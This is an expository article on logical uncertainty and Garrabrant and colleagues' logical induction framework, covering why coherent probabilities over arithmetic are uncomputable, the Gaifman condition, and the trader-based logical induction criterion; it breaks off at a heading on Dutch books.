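# Logical induction and calibrated belief about the uncomputed consequences of a known theory

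## How can one be uncertain about something that already follows from what one knows?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what a reasoner accepts, so settling it requires more computation but no further observation. For example, a person may know how to calculate the digits of pi but never have calculated the millionth one. Similarly, a computer program may have the axioms of arithmetic but not yet have found a proof of some statement about prime numbers. Research on logical uncertainty concerns which probabilities such a reasoner should give to mathematical and computational claims before it has settled them.

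Bayesian probability theory, the standard account of rational degrees of belief, explains how observations should change probabilities but has no rule for how calculation should change them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) tries to fill this gap. It states a criterion that a reasoner's changing probabilities should meet and gives an algorithm that meets it.

### An unseen coin and an uncalculated digit

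Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. Or the observer may have all the information needed but not have had time to do the computation, for example if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd.

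The observer can learn how the coin landed only by looking, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising beliefs. But thinking alone can and should change the observer's beliefs about the digit, without any new fact about the world. Most practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may need a test to find out how strong a batch of steel is, and a calculation to find out what load the equations allow for steel of a given strength.

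People already hold sensible probabilities about facts they haven't calculated. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), an exposition for mathematicians, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. Yuan also suggests 1/ln N as a starting guess for the probability that a very large number N is prime, based on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out. For a number near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. Noticing that the number is odd doubles the probability, and finding that 3 does not divide it raises the probability to about 1 in 77. These small computations change the probability without any change in the number or the laws of arithmetic.

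Opinion about famous conjectures changes in a less orderly way. In a comment on Yuan's article, David Corfield, who has written on the philosophy of mathematics, quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Morgan says experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture did not bear directly on Poincaré's, but according to Morgan, experts then came to agree that both were true.

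### Theories, proofs and computations

A theory is a set of axioms, or a program, from which one can derive statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. A consequence of a theory is a statement that has a proof from the theory's axioms. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 is a consequence of Peano arithmetic. Two of its axioms are that a + 0 = a and that a plus the successor of b (the next number after b) is the successor of a + b. Since 1 is the successor of 0, 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0. And since 1 + 0 = 1, that is the successor of 1, which is 2. The value of a particular digit of pi is also a consequence, but its proof is much longer. If the theory is a program, its output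 on a given input is a consequence, and running the program takes the place of the proof.

A question is computable if some mechanical procedure always finishes with the right answer. The digits of pi are computable, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running. Even a computable question can take too long to answer in practice. Computer scientists often treat a procedure as practical if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² steps, or 10,000 for hundred-digit numbers. Trying every combination on an n-digit lock takes up to 10^n steps, which no machine will ever finish for a hundred digits.

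### Why probability theory has no room for the digit

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and every theorem of the theory has probability 1. Yuan states the axioms for logical statements as three rules: a trivially true statement has probability 1, equivalent statements have equal probability, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

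If A implies B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so the two have the same probability. By the third rule, the probability of B is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "B and not A", and the second term cannot be negative. So P(A) ≤ P(B), which means that whatever follows from a claim must be at least as probable as the claim.

If A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this rule to arithmetic, where it causes a problem. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, the axioms of arithmetic prove it, so given those axioms, "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. (The two need no visible connection, because a provable statement follows from anything.) B must then be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", so its probability must be 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation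 of B, and B must have probability 0. In either case, the rules of probability don't allow the sensible answer of 10%.

A reasoner with coherent probabilities is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It can be uncertain only about statements that its theory neither proves nor disproves. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that coherent probabilities amount to a probability distribution over the theory's models, which are the structures in which all its axioms hold. Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so the statement that it is consistent holds in some models and fails in others, and a coherent reasoner may give it a probability of 90%. But a provable statement holds in every model, so every distribution over the models gives it probability 1.

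The usual defence of the probability axioms leads to the same conclusion. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses the person money whatever happens. Consider a reasoner who will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 4 can sell the reasoner the ticket and keep the 10 cents without risk. The bookmaker needs only to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not, a point Garrabrant and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Yet it is hard to see how the reasoner was irrational to accept that price, apart from having done less arithmetic than the bookmaker.

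Information theory has a similar gap. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) points out that, in Claude Shannon's theory, a deterministic computation on some data cannot add to the information about that data. Yet mathematicians learn from their computations. The essay tentatively suggests that mathematicians have degrees of confidence in statements and in the implications between them. On this model, they become more confident in a premise when they prove one of its consequences and less confident when they disprove one, so mathematics resembles an experimental science whose experiments are calculations.

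Corfield's comment on Yuan's article gives a numerical example. Suppose you have derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, your formula gives the correct area of a flat ring, as any correct formula must. If you had given a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass this test anyway, the total probability of a pass was 60%, and Bayes' theorem raises your confidence to 50/60, or about 83%. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but a logically omniscient reasoner could never do it, because it would have been certain from the start whether the formula passes.

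Some philosophers defend omniscience as an ideal that people fall short of, like the frictionless plane in physics. That may be right as an account of perfect rationality, but it doesn't help someone who has to name a price for the ticket this afternoon. It also doesn't distinguish the person who answers 10% from the person who, for no reason, answers 95%, since neither is omniscient.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

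Good (1950) discusses this difficulty in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. It is natural, at least for betting, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but Good admits that his own theory, like most others, does not permit it. He therefore changes the axiom that equivalent statements have equal probability, so that it applies only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. Under the new axiom, a set of beliefs with a hidden contradiction becomes unreasonable only when the contradiction is found. Good thought the matter had practical uses, since applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming a theorem simply because it is very likely.

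Leonard Savage, whose work did much to establish the theory of personal probability, observed that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. His *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) asked for an extension of the theory that accounts for the cost of thinking. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published the same year, opened with Savage's remark and proposed weaker axioms that bind a person only as far as their reasoning has gone.

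These repairs no longer require the reasoner to treat an unproved implication as if it were proved, so they permit 10%, but they also permit 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's rules, and later proposals like them, take effect once someone has proved the implication and leave open what to believe before that. People who design AI systems still face this question. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which concerns a proposed system for estimating the probability of statements, uses the term "computational uncertainty" for the probabilities between 0 and 1 that the predictor gives to statements it could in principle deduce.

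### What a good answer would have to do

Since nobody could say in advance what a solution would look like, much of the literature consists of desiderata, properties that a good method should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen, six of which describe most of what one would want from the probabilities themselves.

- The method should be computable. A reasoner can always learn more by thinking longer, so its beliefs about mathematics are never finished, but a mechanical procedure should produce them at each stage.
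- Its probabilities should be coherent in the limit. With unlimited time they should settle on values that obey the probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The demand concerns the limit because no computable method can have fully coherent probabilities about arithmetic at any finite stage.
- They should be approximately coherent now. Take the claims that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1 on input 7. A reasoner who sees that both cannot be true should give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, long before running the program. Coherence in the limit does not secure this. It would allow a reasoner to be certain of both claims right up to the moment when the program finishes.
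- The method should use statistical patterns. Where a reasoner has nothing better to go on, the probability of a claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives about 10% for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" when n is large.
- The method should be calibrated: among statements given probability p, a proportion of about p should be true. If 80 out of 100 claims that a reasoner put at 30% prove true, its figures are not much use to anyone.
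- It should hold no extreme belief without proof. Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, so a reasoner who starts with 0 for an unproved conjecture is stuck there whatever turns up. Statisticians know the advice to avoid such values as Cromwell's law, and here it extends to every mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted.

None of these requirements is enough alone. Calibration, for example, is easy to achieve. On any list that contains each statement together with its negation, a reasoner who answers 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated, but the answers give no information about which statements are true. The problem is hard because a procedure that can actually run must meet all six requirements at once.

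The seventeen demands come from different authors over several decades, and they cannot all be met together. One of them, which goes back to Gaifman, is that belief in a universal claim ("every number has this property") should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more of the instances. No method can satisfy it and also be both computable and coherent in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave it up. They designed their algorithm to meet just two of the seventeen, computability and a weakened protection against Dutch books, and proved that ten others follow, including the remaining five on the list above. They take this as evidence that the weakened Dutch book condition captures part of what good reasoning about logical facts consists in. They grant that people can disagree about how well the algorithm meets some of the demands, since it meets several only in the long run,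 with errors that may shrink slowly.

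## Why can a computable predictor not simply have coherent probabilities?

No program, however slow, can calculate coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic, even if it only has to return, for any sentence and any margin of error, a number within that margin of the sentence's probability. This follows from the work of Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser in the 1930s.

### Turning probabilities into a complete theory

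A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves one of the two. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, is not complete. It follows from Gödel's and Rosser's work that no program can sort the sentences of arithmetic into accepted and rejected ones so that the accepted sentences are consistent, include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and, for every sentence, include either it or its negation.

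Suppose that a program D did this sorting. Someone could then write a program R that runs D on the sentence "R outputs 1" and outputs 0 if D accepts the sentence and 1 if D rejects it. (R can be written because a program can refer to its own text.) Peano arithmetic proves the result of every finished computation, since a proof can go through the steps one by one. If D accepts "R outputs 1", then R outputs 0 and Peano arithmetic proves this, so the accepted sentences contradict each other. If D rejects it, then R outputs 1, and D has rejected a theorem.

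Now suppose that a program calculates coherent probabilities P. It can use them to complete arithmetic by going through all the sentences in a fixed order and building a list of accepted ones. Let C be the conjunction of everything accepted so far and A the next sentence. The probability axioms give

P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not A).

At least one of the two terms on the right is half of P(C) or more, and therefore more than a third of P(C). The program calculates both terms more and more precisely until it confirms that one is more than a third of P(C), and then accepts A or "not A" accordingly.

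The threshold is a third because the program could get stuck with a threshold of a half. If P(C) is 0.6 and both terms are exactly 0.3, the program cannot confirm at any finite precision that either term is at least half of P(C). But with a margin of error of 0.05, it can confirm that both are more than a third of P(C), and it can then take either.

After n steps, the conjunction of the accepted sentences has a probability greater than (1/3)^n, and therefore never 0. This keeps the list consistent with Peano arithmetic, because if Peano arithmetic refuted the conjunction, its negation would be a theorem with probability 1 and the conjunction would have probability 0. For the same reason, the program never accepts the negation of a theorem, so it accepts every theorem. The program would therefore produce a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

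The proof sets no limit on running time, so faster computers would not help. But the result depends on the theory. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides every sentence of arithmetic with addition but without multiplication. A program can therefore have coherent probabilities for that theory by assigning probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood.

### The Gaifman condition

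Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how far coherent probabilities must be from computable. They start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any logic of inductive reasoning: its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible enough for a learning machine to use. They take the first to require at least the language of arithmetic, and treat computability as the best way to meet the second.

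Much of the earlier work in this field assumed a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964. It connects a general claim with its instances:

P(every number has property F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, 2, ..., n all have property F).

Coherence alone does not require the Gaifman condition. A coherent predictor may give a probability of 90% to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that is, that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If the claim is true, Peano arithmetic proves each instance of it (such as "the number 5 does not encode such a proof"), so the predictor gives every instance a probability of 1. The Gaifman condition would then require it to give the claim itself a probability of 1.

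The Gaifman condition is attractive because it lets a predictor learn general laws. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show this with a short calculation. A general claim implies its instances, so its probability given that the first n instances hold is P(claim) / P(first n instances). Suppose the claim starts at 1%. As n grows, the probability that the first n instances all hold falls, and when it reaches 1.25%, confidence in the claim is 80%. Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator converges to 1%, so confidence approaches certainty. Without the condition, the denominator might never fall below 2%, and confidence would then never exceed 50%. To learn the law, the predictor must also give the claim a starting probability above 0.

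In arithmetic, however, the Gaifman condition leaves no room for uncertainty at all. Mercier and colleagues prove that if coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic satisfy it, they equal 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. The proof adds one quantifier ("every" or "some") at a time:

1. A finite calculation settles a sentence such as 7 × 8 = 56. Peano arithmetic proves the true sentences of this kind and refutes the false ones, so coherence already gives them probability 1 or 0.
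2. Take "some number has property F", where a finite calculation can check each number. If 12 has the property, then "one of the numbers from 0 to 12 has it" has probability 1, and so does the whole claim. If no number has it, every such finite claim has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition the whole claim does too.
3. "Every number has property F" is the negation of "some number lacks it", so its probability is also 1 or 0.
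4. A sentence with more quantifiers has instances with fewer, which the earlier steps have already settled, so the same argument applies again.

A predictor that met the Gaifman condition would therefore have to assign Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) probability 1 from the start if it is true, and 0 if it is false. It would also have to assign probability 1 to truths that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Formulas can pick out some sets that no program can decide, such as the theorems of Peano arithmetic and the programs that eventually stop. Probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition cannot be defined even by a formula of arithmetic, so no program can compute them.

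Gaifman and Marc Snir, who developed this approach in 1982, knew about the difficulty and proposed to count probabilities as definable if they are definable for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white." Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, which was to assign probabilities to mathematically complex statements too.

The Gaifman condition may still hold after it is removed from the list of axioms. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from the other axioms if the only structures considered are those whose objects are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. They therefore base their weaker axioms on what Peano arithmetic proves, which gives coherence in the sense used here.

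### Computable in the limit

Mercier and colleagues show that, without the Gaifman condition, some coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic are computable in the limit. This means a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each sentence that converges to the sentence's probability. Similarly, a program can guess whether another program will ever stop by running it and guessing "never" until that program stops. The guess changes at most once and always ends up right, although Turing proved that no program can decide the question. But while the guess is still "never", nobody can tell in general whether it is final.

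Mercier and colleagues' construction also goes through all the sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless Peano arithmetic, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it. A program cannot confirm that no refutation exists, but it can accept a sentence provisionally and reverse its verdict if it finds a refutation. The verdict on each sentence changes only finitely many times. The resulting completion assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1, so the construction takes weighted averages of several completions to get values in between.

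Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) had already described a more natural example. A random process writes down a theory one sentence at a time, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and rejects any sentence that contradicts the ones before it. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so it eventually appears and has probability 1. If the process starts from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the probabilities are coherent over Peano arithmetic.

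No program can run this process exactly, since it would have to recognise every contradiction, so Demski gives an approximation. To estimate the probability of A, the program writes a random theory in each round. In round t, it searches for contradictions for a time t after adding each sentence, and removes the sentence if it finds any. The round ends when A or "not A" appears. The share of rounds that end with A converges to A's probability, because later rounds search for longer and miss fewer contradictions.

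Demski's process draws single sentences, which is awkward for a theory like Peano arithmetic that has infinitely many axioms. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of blog posts, describes a later version by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and the posts' author that draws random programs that print sentences. One program can print infinitely many axioms. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that all of Peano arithmetic can therefore have positive probability without being put in at the start.

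A guess from a program of this kind gives no definite information about the final probability. The estimate may be 0.93 after a million rounds while the limit is 0.02. No improvement to the program can solve this in general. If a program could also calculate, for every sentence, a bound on the error in its current guess, it could run until that bound was small enough and so compute the probability to any precision, which the completion proof shows is impossible.

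Mercier and colleagues also rule out a program that approaches every probability from below, so that each guess is a lower bound. If "not A" has a probability of at least 0.3, then A has a probability of at most 0.7, so lower bounds on every sentence also provide upper bounds. As the two bounds converge, they give the probability to any precision. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same reasoning for a normalised form of Ray Solomonoff's prior, an idealised method for predicting sequences of bits. This normalised form is also computable in the limit but not computable.

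Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit values are useless in practice: "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." Probabilities that are computable only in the limit come with no guarantee about how fast the estimates converge. Mercier and colleagues consider the reply that statisticians rely on long-run results all the time, but large-sample statistics does have such guarantees, and sensible scientists check that the rate is reasonable before they trust an estimate.

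### Learning general laws from their instances

A predictor that does not satisfy the full Gaifman condition might still satisfy part of it. A Π1 sentence says that every number passes some test that a finite calculation can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. A Π2 sentence says that for every number there is another number such that the two pass such a test together. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. It seems reasonable to require that a predictor's confidence in every true Π1 sentence approach 1, since the predictor can keep checking more instances.

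Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that if a computable predictor's probabilities converge to 1 for every true Π1 sentence and meet some plausible coherence conditions, then they converge to arbitrarily low values for some short, true Π2 sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released the result with *New report* (2014), which gives the abstract.

This can happen with a sentence about the predictor itself. Let S be the sentence "after every day there is another day on which the predictor gives S a probability below 1%". S is Π2 because a finite calculation can find the predictor's probability for S on any given day.

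Suppose that S is false. Then from some day on, say day 500, the probability of S never falls below 1%. This is a true Π1 sentence, so the predictor becomes certain of it. Since it contradicts S, the probability of S must converge to 0, which is impossible if that probability never falls below 1% from day 500 on. So S is true. The probability of S therefore falls below 1% again and again, and its limit cannot be higher than 1%. The same argument works for any smaller threshold.

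The predictor ends up almost certain that S is false, although S is true and Peano arithmetic proves each of its instances. The argument uses only one rule of coherence, that a sentence has probability 0 if it contradicts one with probability 1, so relaxing coherence a little would not help. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for the result that no computable procedure can converge to beliefs that are weakly coherent, avoid extreme probabilities without proof and satisfy Gaifman's condition on general claims.

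This excludes the prior of Hutter and colleagues, which they designed to confirm every general claim that could be true. Their construction lists all the sentences that hold in some structure where, roughly, every object has a name. It picks one such structure for each sentence and gives the structures weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the structures in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability, and the Gaifman condition holds. But to compute these probabilities, a program would need to know which sentences belong on the list and which are true in each structure. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski's result means that no computable sequence of guesses even converges to these probabilities for all sentences.

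Demski's prior has a computable approximation, so it cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. A predictor that uses this prior is not guaranteed to give a true general law a probability approaching 1 as it checks more instances.

### Incoherent beliefs with a coherent limit

A program can still produce a sequence of incoherent belief states whose limit is coherent, as Demski's approximation does. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) argues that a predictor needs such approximations anyway, because coherent probabilities cannot represent uncertainty about the results of computations.

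However, a coherent limit is a weak requirement, since beliefs can contradict each other for any length of time before they settle. A logical inductor's beliefs also become coherent in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from a stronger condition on the whole sequence of beliefs and the bets that someone with limited computing time could make against it.

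## What does the logical induction criterion require?

The logical induction criterion treats a predictor's probabilities as prices at which anyone can bet against the predictor. It requires that no betting strategy with limited computing time can make unlimited gains from those prices while risking only a limited amount. To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues define which proved statements are available to the predictor, what an order to buy or sell is, and what an order is worth while the truth of the statement it bets on is still unknown.

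### Proved statements and plausible worlds

Time is divided into numbered days, and a computable procedure called a deductive process lists more proved statements each day. Formally, the process is a sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The predictor can read the list and must give good probabilities to sentences that are not yet on it.

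A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence in the language. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and is consistent with the meanings of "not", "and", "or" and "if". For example, a world that makes A true must make "not A" false. But a plausible world may make "7 × 8 = 56" false as long as the sentences in D_n do not rule this out.

Let A be the claim that a program outputs 0 on input 7, and B the claim that it outputs 1. At first there are plausible worlds for all four combinations of truth values, even the one in which the program outputs both numbers. Two combinations remain once the list contains "A or B" and "not both A and B", and one remains once it also contains the program's actual output.

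This notion of a world is deliberately loose so that a program can check whether a finite number of truth values fit a finite list of sentences. A predictor would have to be logically omniscient to know which worlds are really consistent with arithmetic.

### Prices and orders

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, one for each day. Each list assigns every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so P_n(A) = 0.75 means that a share in A costs 75 cents on day n and that the predictor gives A a probability of 75%. The predictor must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at the day's price. Unlike dealers in real markets, it buys and sells at the same price.

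Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the predictor fills in one column at a time. Only the number it has written down by day n counts as its belief on day n, which separates what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones if the sum is much longer.

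A trader is a strategy that issues an order each day for shares in finitely many sentences. The number of shares may depend on all the prices up to and including that day's, as long as it varies continuously with them, and a negative number means a sale. An order for x_1 shares in the sentence A_1, x_2 shares in A_2 and so on has the following value in a world W:

x_1 × (W(A_1) − P_n(A_1)) + x_2 × (W(A_2) − P_n(A_2)) + ...

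Here W(A_1) is 1 if A_1 is true in W and 0 if it is false. Each term is the number of shares times the difference between what a share pays and what it cost.

In one example in *Logical Induction*, a trader buys 4 shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells 1 share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the order costs $2.47. Before the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2", there is a plausible world in which that sentence is false and the other two are true. In that world the trader's 4 shares are worthless and it owes $4 on the shares it sold, so it loses $6.47. After the listing, the trader gains $1.53 in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 in worlds where it is true, so it is sure to profit even though the conjecture is still open.

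### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's net worth in a world is the total value, in that world, of all its orders so far. On any given day, a trader usually has many possible net worths, one for each world plausible that day. The trader exploits the market if its possible net worths across all days never fall below some fixed number but have no upper limit.

In symbols, let T_1, T_2, ... be the trader's orders, and let W(T_1 + ... + T_n) be its net worth in the world W after day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

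{ W(T_1 + ... + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

is bounded below and not bounded above. A trader is efficiently computable if it works out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The definition of the criterion is then a single sentence: a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor over that deductive process, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process.

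A market violates the criterion only if some efficiently computable trading strategy has potential gains that grow without bound while its potential losses stay bounded. The criterion allows a trader to profit by luck, or even to make a sure profit occasionally.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has paid $4.50 by the end of day 9, which is the most it could have lost. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

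A trader can also exploit a market without buying a sentence that someone later proves. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares in A at 20 cents and 10 in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process lists "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the 20 shares together are worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can keep buying.

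### An example: two claims for 90 cents

Consider a slow program that outputs either 0 or 1 on every input. Let A_n be the claim that it outputs 0 on input n, and B_n the claim that it outputs 1. On day n the market prices A_n at 0.50 and B_n at 0.40, and a trader buys one share in each for 0.90. The value of the purchase depends on the world:

| World | Shares pay | Value after the cost of 0.90 |
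|---|---|---|
| Only A_n is true | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Only B_n is true | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Neither is true | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Both are true | 2.00 | +1.10 |

Once the deductive process has established that exactly one of the claims is true, the last two rows are no longer plausible. The trader is then guaranteed 10 cents, even if it can't predict what the program outputs.

Suppose the same prices appear for every input. A trader who buys each pair on its day might not exploit the market, because settlement can be slow. If the process settles input n only on day 2^n, it has settled nine inputs by day 1,000. The trader has earned 90 cents on those but paid $891.90 for the 991 pairs still open. In a plausible world where all the open claims are false, its net worth is −$891, and this figure keeps falling.

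A more patient trader buys one pair and waits until it is worth $1.00 in every plausible world before buying the next. After k completed rounds it has made $0.10 × k, and while another pair is open its net worth is at worst $0.10 × k − $0.90. It never risks more than $0.90, and its gains have no limit. It also needs little computing time, because it only has to write down two short sentences and check what the deductive process has settled, without running the slow program itself. A market with these prices therefore fails the criterion. If the two prices add up to more than $1.00, the trader can sell the pair instead. At $0.70 and $0.45, it sells both shares for $1.15 and later pays out $1.00.

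The patient trader gets infinitely many chances to trade even if the gap reaches 10 cents only on inputs 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The same holds for any other fixed gap, however small, so the criterion requires P_n(A_n) + P_n(B_n) to approach 1 as n grows.

The criterion allows errors on a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23. Some traders would make a lot of money that day, but each would make only a finite amount.

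The criterion can also allow an error that shrinks fast enough. If the gap on day n is 1/n² dollars, a trader who buys one pair at a time earns less than $1.65 in total and could not make unlimited profits even by reinvesting. This leniency depends on the delay in settlement. If the process has already listed "exactly one of A_n and B_n is true" by day n, the purchase carries no risk, so the trader can buy n² pairs at once and make a dollar every day. The criterion is therefore much stricter about relations already listed than about those the predictor has to anticipate.

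### Why traders face limits

The criterion requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices because some sentences are about the market itself. Let S_n be the sentence "the price of S_n on day n is below 50 cents". Without this requirement, a trader could buy one share of S_n when its price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and the trader makes 60 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the trader keeps the sale price. The trader would make at least 50 cents each time whatever the prices are, so no computable market could satisfy the criterion.

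A trader with continuous orders cannot switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between, so that it does nothing at 50 cents. In general, if a trader with continuous orders would buy at one price and sell at another, there is a price between them at which it does not trade, and the market can set that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement as a limit on precision, since a trader cannot react sharply to an arbitrarily small difference in price. The limit restricts traders only slightly. Several of the paper's proofs first describe a trader with a sharp threshold and then replace it with a gradual one that makes nearly the same trades.

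The limit on losses is needed because some questions never get settled. Suppose the theory can neither prove nor refute a sentence C, so worlds where C is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible forever. One trader buys a share in C every day, and another sells one. At a price of p, the buyer gains 1 − p if C is true, and the seller gains p if it is false. These possible gains add up to $1 a day, so at least one trader's possible gains grow without limit, whatever the prices are. If that alone counted as exploitation, every market would fail the criterion. At a steady price of 60 cents, the limit on losses disqualifies both traders, because the buyer loses 60 cents a day if C is false and the seller loses 40 cents a day if it is true.

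Without a limit on computing time, a trader could run the slow program on input n before placing its order, so the market would have to be right about computations of any length by day n. A trader could also run the market's own program to find the price of S_n in advance, then decide whether to buy or sell without looking at the market's prices. The continuity requirement would not prevent this, so again no computable market could satisfy the criterion. The predictor must therefore be able to spend more time computing its prices than any one trader spends computing its orders.

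Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the work, that using polynomial time as the limit is not crucial to the definition. A limit of n² steps would give less capable predictors that run faster, while polynomial time is convenient because combining two polynomial-time procedures usually gives another one.

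A forum post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, shows that the choice of complexity class for traders matters little in principle. If a logical inductor and its deductive process are considered only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the n-th day in the series is 2^(2^n), they form a market that no exponential-time trader can exploit. If such a trader existed, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by making the same trades on those days and none on the others, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor. The polynomial-time trader would have enough time because, by the n-th of these days, polynomial time is longer than the exponential-time trader needs for its n-th order. Using only these days therefore gives the guarantee of a stronger criterion, although the gaps between them grow very fast.

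The average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs a counterexample from an ordinary logical inductor and one built to withstand traders with more time, enough to compute whether certain hard sentences are true. The second is also a logical inductor, because a market that withstands stronger traders also withstands weaker ones. Suppose the ordinary one prices each hard sentence at 50 cents, while the other prices the true ones near $1 and the false ones near 0. The averages are then about 75 cents and 25 cents. A polynomial-time trader could not compute which sentences are true by itself, but it can tell from the average prices. It buys at 75 cents, sells at 25 cents, and makes about 25 cents each time. A logical inductor's prices must therefore fully reflect any information they reveal.

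### Comparison with Dutch books

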